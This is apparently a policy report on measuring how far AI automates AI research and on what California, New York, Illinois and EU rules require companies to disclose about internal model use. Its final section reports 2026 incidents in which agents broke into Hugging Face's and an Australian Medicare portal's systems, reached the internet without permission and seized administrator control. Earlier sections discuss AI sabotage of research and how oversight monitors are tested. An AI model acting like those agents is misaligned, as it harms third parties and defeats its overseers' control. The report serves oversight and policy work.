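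Chan and colleagues' metric on high-stakes decisions covers choices such as whether to launch a training run, how to divide computing power between teams and whether to deploy a model. For each decision, the people responsible would answer a short survey on whether AI proposed the options or supplied the analysis, whether they adopted its recommendation almost unchanged, how crucial AI was and how they oversaw it. A company could add these questions to its existing sign-off forms once it had defined which decisions count as high-stakes.

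The answers would be subjective, and staff might understate their reliance on AI to protect their reputations. The survey also wouldn't measure the quality of the decisions, so if AI contributes heavily to bad ones, the metric will overstate how much useful work the company has automated. Chan and colleagues rate the metric as highly sensitive because the answers could reveal a company's strategy.

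A permission list records what human approval, if any, an agent needs to change production code, start a training run, deploy a model or open sensitive data. Companies already have to set these permissions, so the extra work is mainly collecting them from different teams and keeping them current. A detailed list could expose security weaknesses, but a summary would be less sensitive.

Practice can differ from the formal rules, because managers may grant exceptions freely or approve requests without much thought. The decision survey helps detect this. If the rules require a person to approve every large training run, but the survey shows that approvers nearly always accept the AI's recommendation unchanged, the government has a reason to ask how carefully they review those recommendations.

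Pistillo and colleagues propose testing this directly. A company would insert deliberately flawed proposals from agents into the approval process and report how many the approvers rejected. It would also list the decisions it reserves for people, describe any case in which an agent made one anyway, and report how much computing power agents may use on experiments of their own choosing. The test would probably overstate somewhat how well approvers normally perform, since people behave differently when they suspect a test.

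### Researchers' time

To measure how researchers spend their time, Chan and colleagues suggest software that recognises what is on their screens and sorts it into categories. Some categories cover research, such as writing code and designing experiments, while others cover work with AI, such as instructing agents and checking their output. A shift from research to supervising AI would be strong evidence of automation, and the time spent checking output would show how much effort researchers put into oversight.

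Time-tracking software would miss the time a researcher spends thinking through a problem on a walk, and it could not distinguish carefully reviewing a document from leaving it open. A change in company priorities can also shift how researchers spend their time, even without more automation. The totals have low to moderate sensitivity, although employees may object to the tracking.

Even accurate time data can give a misleading impression of speed, because the work AI doesn't speed up limits the overall gain (Amdahl's law). Suppose a hypothetical project takes 100 hours, 40 of them spent on coding. If AI makes coding ten times as fast, coding takes 4 hours and the other work still takes 60. The project now takes 64 hours, so it is about 1.56 times as fast. The tracking software would show coding falling from 40% of the project's hours to about 6%. Someone who saw only that figure might think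 AI had sped up the research far more than it had.

Late in the process, by contrast, automating the last human bottleneck could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics, as Chan and colleagues point out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI does 95 of the original 100 hours of work a hundred times as fast. People still need 5 hours for their part, so the project runs about 17 times as fast as it did without AI. If AI then speeds up those 5 hours by the same factor, the project runs 100 times as fast, although the automated share has risen by only five percentage points.

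### Computing power and money

The compute distribution metric would show how a company divides its computing power between activities such as training, experiments, evaluation, internal use of finished models and serving customers. Chan and colleagues would watch internal use most closely, especially compared with customer use. If internal use grows much faster, agents may be taking on more of the research, whereas if both grow together, the company may just be getting bigger.

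Companies track computing use closely for budgeting, but they don't all sort it into the same categories. The figures can also change for reasons unrelated to automation. A more efficient model needs less computing for the same work, so the share of computing used internally could fall while automation increases. The figures are highly sensitive because a rival could learn from them how much computing power the company has and how productively it uses it. In 2024, many companies stopped disclosing even the computing power used for their initial training runs.

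Outsiders can partly estimate how AI companies divide their research resources. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. They found no data on the share of research spending that goes to running AI models to do research, the figure most directly related to automation.

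Capital share is a simpler indicator. It is the share of a company's total research spending, including salaries, that goes to computing, and it should rise as AI replaces human work. Finance departments already have most of the data, and the figure reveals little about the company's techniques.

The capital share can also rise for reasons other than automation. A hypothetical company that spends $9 billion a year on computing for research and $1 billion on staff and everything else has a capital share of 90%. If it buys more chips the next year to train a larger model, and its computing costs rise to $19 billion, the share rises to 95% even though AI does no more of the research than before. The company could also have reached 95% by keeping its computing costs at $9 billion and cutting everything else to about $474 million, perhaps because agents had replaced more than half its researchers.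 A government that received only the percentage could not tell which had happened, but headcount and the dollar amounts would make it clear.

### Attempts to subvert research

A subversion incident occurs when an AI system tries to undermine real research, for example by sabotaging an experiment, planting a hidden weakness in code or manipulating test results. Chan and colleagues propose that the company record what happened in each incident, the context, how staff discovered it and how serious it was. The company would also judge whether the system appeared to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. This may be hard to judge, because a model's account of its own reasoning can be misleading.

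Like Anthropic's blocking rate, the count can rise because monitoring improves, even if behaviour stays the same. Chan and colleagues rate these data as moderately to highly sensitive because disclosure could damage confidence in a company's products or reveal weaknesses to attackers.

Oversight tests help to interpret the count. Pistillo and colleagues want these tests to cover human reviewers as well as automated monitors. A company would plant flaws throughout its agents' work and report the share that neither the monitors nor the reviewers noticed. The US Transportation Security Administration similarly tests airport screeners by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray displays. Apollo Research has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors this way, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers.

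Another indicator would be the delay between an agent's action and a person's fix. Anthropic's staff review about 50 cases a week. At that rate, they would need 100 weeks to clear an incident that raised 5,000 flags. The company could presumably work faster in an emergency, though nobody knows by how much.

### The metrics for governments

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting and name four promising indicators to include: AI use in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, compute distribution and capital share. They suggest that companies themselves start using two other measures, permission lists and time tracking.

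Governments might receive the four metrics as industry-wide totals or averages, which would protect each company's secrets but could also hide the most important change, a sudden acceleration at a single company. If one of five companies raised its internal share of computing from 10% to 50% and the others did not change theirs, the simple average would rise by only eight percentage points. A government worried about such a jump would need that company's own figure. It would also need a way to check the figure, because a company that feared intervention might understate how much it had automated.

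Participants in the 2025 CSET workshop ranked a different set of indicators. Toner and colleagues marked those that seemed especially feasible to collect now and those that would be especially valuable.

| Category | Indicator | Easy to collect | Most valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad abilities | Tasks that take people a long time | Yes | Yes |
| Broad abilities | "Messy" tasks with unclear goals or measures of success | | Yes |
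| Broad abilities | Learning new facts and skills on the fly | | Yes |
| Research benchmarks | Software and hardware engineering | Yes | |
| Research benchmarks | Running experiments | Yes | |
| Research benchmarks | Coming up with ideas | | |
| Research benchmarks | Strategy and leadership | | |
| Inside companies | Distribution of research spending | | |
| Inside companies | Hiring and layoffs | | |
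| Inside companies | Size and sophistication of tasks given to AI | | Yes |
| Inside companies | Kinds of task that research involves | | |
| Inside companies | Gap between internal and public models | Yes | |
| Inside companies | Pace of progress in AI research | Yes | Yes |
| Inside companies | Researchers' impressions | Yes | Yes |

CSET gave neither mark to the distribution of spending, whereas two of Chan and colleagues' four candidate indicators for governments concern computing and money. The disagreement is partly about what the data are for. Spending figures are regular and auditable, which suits a reporting system, but they indicate automation only indirectly. CSET gave both marks to researchers' impressions. These are quick to gather and can reveal where people remain essential, but a regulator would struggle to compare them between companies.

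The skills needed for AI research range from engineering to higher-level work such as generating ideas and setting strategy. Full automation requires the higher-level skills, but Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for them when they wrote, and strong results there might appear only shortly before full automation. They suggest watching how quickly AI improves on benchmarks of lower-level skills. For tasks inside companies, one of their proposed measures is the share of research improvements for which AI would deserve to be first author. This reflects contribution to research better than a count of lines of code does, although researchers already disagree about first authorship on work done entirely by humans.

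### Could the data settle the dispute?

Toner and colleagues doubt that new data would resolve disagreements about where automation leads, partly because people hold different models of how it proceeds. Toner and colleagues describe four such models. In the explosion model, AI takes over more and more of the research, and each improvement speeds up the next. Productivity gains grow from 20% to tenfold and then a hundredfold, and bottlenecks are soon overcome. In the fizzle model, automation also spreads, but further advances take so much more effort that capabilities level off.

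In the Amdahl model, as in the coding example above, the work that AI cannot do holds back the rest. In the expanding pie model, progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new work that only people can do, so researchers remain central.

If AI did 90% of a company's research and progress had not accelerated, someone who expects an explosion could say that the last 10% is limiting progress and will soon be automated, while someone who expects a fizzle could say that new ideas are getting harder to find. The same figures fit the Amdahl model without any adjustment, and they fit the expanding pie model if researchers have moved on to new tasks. A sudden acceleration would not settle the disagreement either, because a sceptic could reply that AI had automated the tasks that are unusually easy to specify and score, and would soon run out of them.

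Theory partly supports this pessimism. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which AI research can start to amplify itself before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can be rapid without any self-amplification. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that growing automation may be needed just to maintain the current pace. Even so, it considers metrics of AI's contribution to AI research the most direct evidence available.

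Better data could still narrow the dispute. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if a company stopped adding staff and computing power. It requires this product to be greater than one:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The return to research is how much algorithmic efficiency rises when research effort rises by 1%, where effort includes staff, experiments and the running of AI researchers. If the product of the terms is below one, progress gradually slows unless the company keeps adding resources.

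To apply this, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculate that each one-point rise would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive to meet the threshold. They roughly estimate that the actual gain since coding agents appeared is 9%, though they see signs that it is growing. The estimate relies on reported gains in engineers' productivity, which are weak evidence, and they stress that the uncertainty is vast. For instance, published estimates of how fast algorithms improve across the whole development process range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year.

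Companies could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how fast their algorithms improve, what share of technical advances comes from AI, and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI models. Compute distribution and capital share are each ambiguous alone, as the chip purchase example shows, but they would supply part of the spending data for this calculation.

Crossing the threshold would not prove that an explosion had begun, because the acceleration might be temporary. If AI improved only one part of model training, progress would slow again once other parts became the bottleneck. Software running at half its maximum efficiency can at most double in speed, however capable the agent working on it.

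The objection is therefore strong against using indicators to predict the long run, but much weaker against using them to decide on oversight. Chan and colleagues give the example of a company that relies more on AI for high-stakes decisions while defects in AI-produced work increase. That would be a reason to ask for closer human review under any of the four models.

### Do people understand the work?

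Time spent on review and low defect rates are only indirect signs that staff understand what their agents have built. Bodkin and colleagues found that the companies' figures neither measure this understanding nor trigger any limit on research, and they see the same two gaps in Chan and colleagues' metrics. The companies do have other thresholds. Anthropic has its "factor of 2", and the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "High" level for models that help as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineering assistant would.

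Choosing the level at which the metrics should trigger limits is hard. In the survey by Field, Douglas and Krueger, one researcher warned that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the risk of an intelligence explosion. Bodkin and colleagues would avoid this problem with a "comprehension audit" that tests understanding directly.

Independent auditors with access to the company's systems pick a piece of research, such as a new training method or a completed experiment. They study it without telling the team responsible, then call the team to a meeting at short notice, similar to the oral defence of a thesis. For up to about 90 minutes, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and what the results mean. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to answer questions. Between them, they must understand every important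 aspect of the work, though they don't have to explain the model's inner workings beyond what the field understands.

If a team fails the audit, the company pauses work on that project and any release that depends on it until the team has closed the gap in its understanding. After repeated failures, the whole unit can lose its authority to release systems. To discourage cramming, the auditors look for evidence that the team understood the work when they approved it. The company may not punish individuals for a poor result, which discourages scapegoating.

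The auditors would examine only a sample of projects. If a fraction *f* of projects would fail and the auditors choose *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance. At 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits, so the auditors would have to look for warning signs as well as sampling at random.

Bodkin and colleagues looked for one such sign in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell to 36% of their earlier rate for changes with detectable AI use and to 46% for other changes. Over the same period, the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code. If reviewers wrote as many comments as before on almost three times as much code, the rate would fall by about this much. The data are therefore consistent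 with people still reviewing the code but giving each line less attention. Among changes with no detectable AI use, the share that received a human review stayed at about 80%.

Open-source projects are an imperfect guide to private laboratories, and the audits have not been tried in practice. The grading standards are immature, and few outside organisations have the expertise to apply them. The organisations that do have it depend mostly on the companies' voluntary cooperation, which could make them reluctant to fail a company.

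## What state laws and the European code require about internal use

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to report to the state on catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. The European Union's code of practice sets out how developers can meet the safety duties in the EU AI Act. The three laws and the code all apply, to some degree, to models that a company has not released, but none of them requires a company to report how much of its research is done by AI.

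### Who must report, and what

California acted first. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers have regular duties about internal use. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds.

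Revenue is an odd test for internal research, because a well-funded laboratory that sold nothing and used its models only to build better ones could exceed the computing threshold and still owe the state no regular reports. It would have to do little more than report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. The state will have a chance to fix this from 2027, when California's Department of Technology must begin recommending annual updates to the definitions, with the aim that "large frontier developer" should cover well-resourced companies.

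SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, three of which directly concern unreleased models. The company must describe how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally", how it protects the weights (the numbers that training produces) of unreleased models from theft, and how it manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

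SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a report, which can be part of a system card, when it "deploys" a new model. The law defines deploying as making a model available to a third party, so a company doesn't have to publish this report for a model it uses only internally, even though AI researchers call such use "internal deployment."

In Europe, the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses such a risk. Signing the code is voluntary, and a company may show that it complies with the Act in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

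A signatory also writes a framework, which must take into account the models it is developing, selling or using. It gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Before placing a model on the market, it must send the office a Safety and Security Model Report. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code*, the report describes the model, its systemic risks, the measures against them and the justification for releasing it.

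| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports on internal use | Developers above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Signatories whose models have systemic risk |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | AI Office |
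| When | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | Every three months, or on another schedule that the office accepts | Every three months, or on another schedule that the agency accepts | Framework within five business days of its confirmation; Model Report before market release |
| Confidentiality | Summaries exempt from public-records law | Same | Same | AI Act's confidentiality rules |
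| Serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within two days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Fines under the AI Act of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
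| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Rules from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* is the source for the European incident deadlines. All four regimes also shorten the deadline or add duties when an incident is serious enough. The American laws, for example, allow only 24 hours when lives are in immediate danger.

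The American fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of the revenue of any company that counts as large, although penalties can add up because each violation counts separately. Under the AI Act, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

### What a California summary must contain

The provision of SB 53 closest to research automation requires a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of the catastrophic risks of using its frontier models internally. The developer must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and gives the office in writing.

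The law doesn't specify what the summary must contain or set a minimum length. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards for its disclosures and requires developers only to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risk. Yet in the law's opening findings, the California Legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The state's web page for submissions, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, repeats the statutory sentence and links to a secure portal but offers no template.

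What a company reports therefore depends largely on how it reads the sentence. A company can summarise "any assessment" only if it has made one. SB 53 lets each company decide in its own framework how often to assess its internal use, and the state can fine a company that breaks its framework. A company that had promised an assessment before every major internal release would have to carry it out, but one that had promised an assessment every January might have nothing new to summarise in April, July or October.

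The law narrows the subject further by defining "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. CalMatters (2025) reported critics' complaints that the definition leaves out disinformation, discrimination and environmental harm.

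For a government trying to follow research automation, the more important omission is the speed of research. Faster research may lead to dangerous models sooner, but acceleration is not an incident. In its review of Anthropic's Risk Report, METR saw low catastrophic risk in models that had plausibly crossed the company's acceleration threshold. A quarterly summary that reported only the low risk would have been accurate, but the state would have learned nothing about the acceleration.

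Suppose a company filed this: "In August we assessed our most capable internal model under our framework. We concluded that catastrophic risk from internal use remains low because of our monitoring and access controls." Nothing in SB 53 clearly makes this filing insufficient, even though it omits the model's name, the evidence for the conclusion, what staff use the model for, how many agents are running and how often a person checks the agents' work.

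The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. If a company claimed that people review all research code before agents run it, when they review only a small part, the state could seek a penalty. The prohibition is much less effective against a company that doesn't mention code review, because the state would have to show that the omission made something else in the summary misleading.

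Quarterly reporting can also miss a model's entire period of internal use. A guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, gives the example of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff had for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Six weeks can fall between two quarterly filings, so the state could first learn of such a model from the public announcement.

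### Who gets to read the summaries

California exempts the summaries from its public-records law, and the Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The Legislature reasoned that the information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. A company may still publish its own summary. The state's submissions page doesn't show how many summaries the state has received or which companies sent them.

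SB 53 also doesn't require the office to publish such a count later. From January 2027, the office must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information about critical safety incidents, but the law doesn't mention the summaries as part of that report.

The summaries might not be shared widely within government either. They go to an office that specialises in emergencies and may never reach CAISI, the federal body that specialises in testing AI models. SB 53 expressly allows the office and the state's Attorney General to pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the federal government, the Governor and other state bodies, but that provision does not include the summaries. The omission doesn't clearly forbid sharing, but an official who wanted to forward a summary to CAISI would have no express permission and would still have to satisfy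 the need-to-know rule.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* then replaced the act's text with a version close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendment delayed enforcement until January 2027. The remaining differences between the two states' laws matter more for research automation than the similarities.

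New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services may share summaries of internal-use assessments, as well as incident reports, with other government bodies. From 2027, it could therefore give federal officials summaries of a kind that California has no express authority to forward. A company needs the office's agreement to submit its summaries on a schedule other than every three months. From 2028, the office must also produce a yearly report, which may include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The report could describe the summaries in general terms, provided it revealed no trade secrets or security weaknesses.

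The office's most useful power is rulemaking. The RAISE Act authorises it to consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency and are consistent with the Act's purpose. In principle, the office could ask each company, under existing law, which research decisions agents may make without approval. It would have to connect the question to catastrophic risk. Figures on human review have an obvious connection, because a model that nobody checks has more opportunity to evade control. A request for figures on the pace of research would be harder to defend if a company objected.

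New York's law also makes the developers pay for running the scheme, in shares that the department sets. That gives the office a better chance of hiring people who can understand what it receives, though the law doesn't require it to hire technical specialists.

Illinois followed with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The duty to publish a framework begins a year later, as does the law's main novelty, an annual audit by an independent third party.

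The auditor must have no financial interest in the company, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. The company must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its published documents, but it can require the auditor to read them on company premises and take no copies. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days the company must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report.

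Because the audit covers the quarterly summaries and the ban on misleading statements, an auditor could compare what the company told the state with the underlying assessment. Neither California nor New York provides for that check. But the auditor measures the company against the law and the company's own framework, so if the framework contains no commitment about automated research, the auditor has nothing to test on that subject. State officials can request the audit report, although the company may redact trade secrets from their copy.

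### How a company can comply and reveal nothing

A hypothetical developer uses agents to carry out 90% of its research. Its staff approve nearly everything the agents propose, and it uses its best model only internally. The company obeys all three state laws and has signed the European code.

The company's frameworks describe how it tests models before extensive internal use and monitors them for attempts to escape oversight. Because the frameworks describe a procedure, they don't have to state how much work the agents do. The company publishes no transparency report on its best model because no third party has access to that model. It completes its assessments on time, concludes that the risk is low and sends each state a short summary. The Illinois auditor confirms that the company followed its framework. The AI Office receives a Model Report on an older model that the company sells in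 Europe. The report may include the older model's scores on research tasks, but it doesn't have to show how the company uses its best model in its laboratory.

Even if every one of these documents were written honestly, none would include the 90% figure or the approval rate, and no official would have a reason to ask about either.

A conscientious company would probably disclose more. If agents did most of its research with little review, a serious assessment of whether they could circumvent oversight would have to cover this, and the summary might mention it. If a company also put a threshold for research automation in the framework it publishes under SB 53, the state could penalise it for ignoring the threshold. The company could still remove the threshold later, but it would have to publish the change and its justification.

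The incident rules overlap with one of the 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues proposed, the count of attempts by AI systems to subvert research. A developer must report a model that deceives it to defeat its controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The other kinds of critical safety incident all involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises. An agent that quietly spoiled an experiment, or one that broke into another company's systems without hurting anyone, might meet none of these conditions.

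The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires companies that sign it to sort some systemic risks into tiers of severity. For each of those risks, the company's framework must include an estimate of when it expects to have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions. If a signatory set tiers for the risk of losing control of automated research, the AI Office would receive a forecast that no American state requires.

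The code also requires signatories to review their frameworks early in some cases, such as when they materially change how they develop models and can reasonably foresee that the change will make a systemic risk unacceptable. Handing most research to agents would change how a company develops models, but the company itself judges whether the risk has become unacceptable. A company that trusts its monitoring could therefore conclude that it doesn't need an early review.

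### Models that never reach the European market

It is unclear whether the European rules apply to a model a US company uses only internally. Parts of the code suggest they do. Signatories accept that they should assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release, and their frameworks must cover models they are merely "using". They also commit to lighter tests at set points, and a company might set those points by the amount of training or the number of people with access.

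But the firm deadlines depend on a sale or other release. A signatory must complete a full risk assessment at least before it places the model on the market. It must confirm its framework no later than two weeks before that date, and the 12-month limit for reviewing the framework also runs from market release. The AI Act itself excludes research and development on a model before the model reaches the market. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the duties should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

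Suppose a Californian company uses a new model as an automated researcher from June and starts selling it in Europe in September. It must fully assess the model by September, and under the code it should run some tests earlier. Now suppose the company never sells that model but uses it to design a smaller one that it sells in Europe. One could argue that the larger model was essential for providing the product, because the product would not exist in that form without it. One could also argue that the larger model was an internal tool, and that the Act regulates only what the company releases. On the second reading, the company could avoid European scrutiny of its most capable model by not releasing it.

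Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request information from developers, require access to models and order recalls. An information request could go well beyond what the code covers. The Commission could ask a company what share of its research is done by AI agents, or how many of the agents' proposals its staff reject, without waiting for a release or the end of a quarter.

But Article 91 of the AI Act limits such requests to information needed to assess whether a provider complies with the Act. A company might reply that the Act does not cover an unreleased model in California, and whether it does is still an open question. The Commission would have a stronger case if it asked how an unreleased model had contributed to a product on the European market, since it could link the request to the risks of that product. It would still have to know or suspect that the model existed.

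### What a fuller report could contain

Two proposals would specify what the laws leave open about the contents of an internal-use report. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues offer a single standard that companies could use for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European code in the IAPS guide *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. They interpret all three as requiring reports on the risks of internal use. For the code, that interpretation is most defensible for models that companies plan to put on the market.

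Under their standard, a harmful outcome requires all three risk factors and at least one of two "threat vectors", or routes to harm. One route is the insider threat, in which someone inside the company uses a model to cause harm. A company could therefore argue that a model is safe to use by showing that one of the factors is missing, and the guide lists key indicators for each of the six combinations so that this argument can be checked. Stating that the risk is low would no longer be enough, because the company would have to show which condition for harm is not met and how it knows.

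The guide also changes the timing of risk reports, with a new one due whenever a company puts a substantially more capable or riskier model to internal use. For Mythos Preview, the report would have been due when staff gained access, at least six weeks before the public heard of the model. Maheshwari and colleagues intend the insider-threat indicators mainly for confidential submission to regulators. A public account of how well a company detects insider threats could help an insider avoid detection.

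A company can generally focus the report on its most capable or highest-risk internal model, to keep the burden down. That makes sense for judging danger, but it could give a misleading picture of automation. When OpenAI restricted its Astra-class models in August 2026, a report confined to the top model would have shown AI use falling sharply while the research continued on other models. A company also wouldn't necessarily have to file a new report if it gave ten times as much work to a model it had already assessed.

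*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), starts from the use of internal models to automate AI research. It divides what companies should disclose into four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Usage is the category most conspicuously missing from the state laws. A regulator told only about capabilities would know that a model could run experiments, but not whether it was running three a week or most of the company's research programme.

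For each category, the paper weighs the benefits of disclosure against its risks and considers how to reduce those risks. Its framework is meant for both public documents, such as system cards, and the private periodic reports that the laws require, so a company could disclose a sensitive fact privately instead of publishing it or withholding it from everyone. The sensitivity ratings that Chan and colleagues gave their metrics suggest which information might go in each kind of document. The table matches one of those metrics to each heading of the ICML framework. The last column is an illustration and is not part of either proposal.

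| Category | A metric that would fit | Sensitivity, according to Chan and colleagues | Possible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on research tasks | Low | Publish in the system card |
| Usage | Computing power used for each activity | High | Send to the regulator; publish broad trends |
| Safety mitigations | Share of deliberate sabotage attempts that safeguards catch | Low to moderate | Publish the rate; keep the methods of attack confidential |
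| Governance | Actions that agents may take, and the approval each requires | Moderate to high | Send the full list to the regulator; publish a summary |

Secrecy is easier to justify for some of the four rows than for others. Detailed computing figures and permission lists could help a rival or an attacker, but it is harder to see how either would benefit from knowing that safeguards caught, say, 80% of planted sabotage attempts. A low figure might embarrass the company, but that is not a trade-secret or security concern.

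Companies could follow either proposal now, since SB 53 doesn't limit what they can include in a summary. New York could most easily make the contents compulsory, because its office can write additional reporting rules. California's Office of Emergency Services runs the portal and could suggest a template, but SB 53 gives it no express power to prescribe what goes into a summary.

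## When governments learned of the 2026 agent incidents

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google acknowledged incidents involving AI models they were testing or using internally. In the best-documented cases, OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computer systems. The dates show how long it can take a government to find out about an event inside a frontier developer.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

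On 11 July, OpenAI agents taking an internal test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The intrusion lasted until 13 July, and Hugging Face stopped it without knowing whose agents were responsible. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, made the attack public and said that the company had reported it to law enforcement.

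A government therefore knew of the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were behind it. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) gives the same order of events, citing people familiar with the investigation. OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" in the Reuters report but did not specify them, according to Paganini (2026), who summarised the report for Security Affairs.

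OpenAI gave its own timeline in a technical report released in August. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July led to an investigation, which linked OpenAI's agents to the attack on 20 July. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July. Its account of the response mentions lawyers, security advisers and affected companies, but no government agency. OpenAI may have told one privately, but there is no public evidence that any government knew of OpenAI's role before 21 July.

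When "the company knew" is less clear than this chronology suggests. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents communicating in ways OpenAI had not intended and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a test of hacking ability, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. The responders took the service offline and fixed some weaknesses. The tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' communications at the time.

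Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported these missed warnings on 26 August, the day the technical report came out. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published an independent analysis the same day. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. The public account of the earlier warnings therefore depends mainly on OpenAI.

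US officials reacted after the disclosure, and some of them knew little more than the public did. On 31 July, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing. Their letter, which House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published, cites only OpenAI's public statement and press articles. On 3 August, Mack (2026) reported in *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* that fifteen state attorneys general had warned OpenAI to preserve evidence.

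### OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal

News of a second incident took much longer to reach a government, although the victim was a government agency. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent gained unauthorised access to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public data, but the government said no personal information was involved.

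Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email the following afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived.

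The news then moved slowly through the government:

- 15 September: Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) and took the portal offline.
- 17 September: the agency briefed the responsible minister's advisers.
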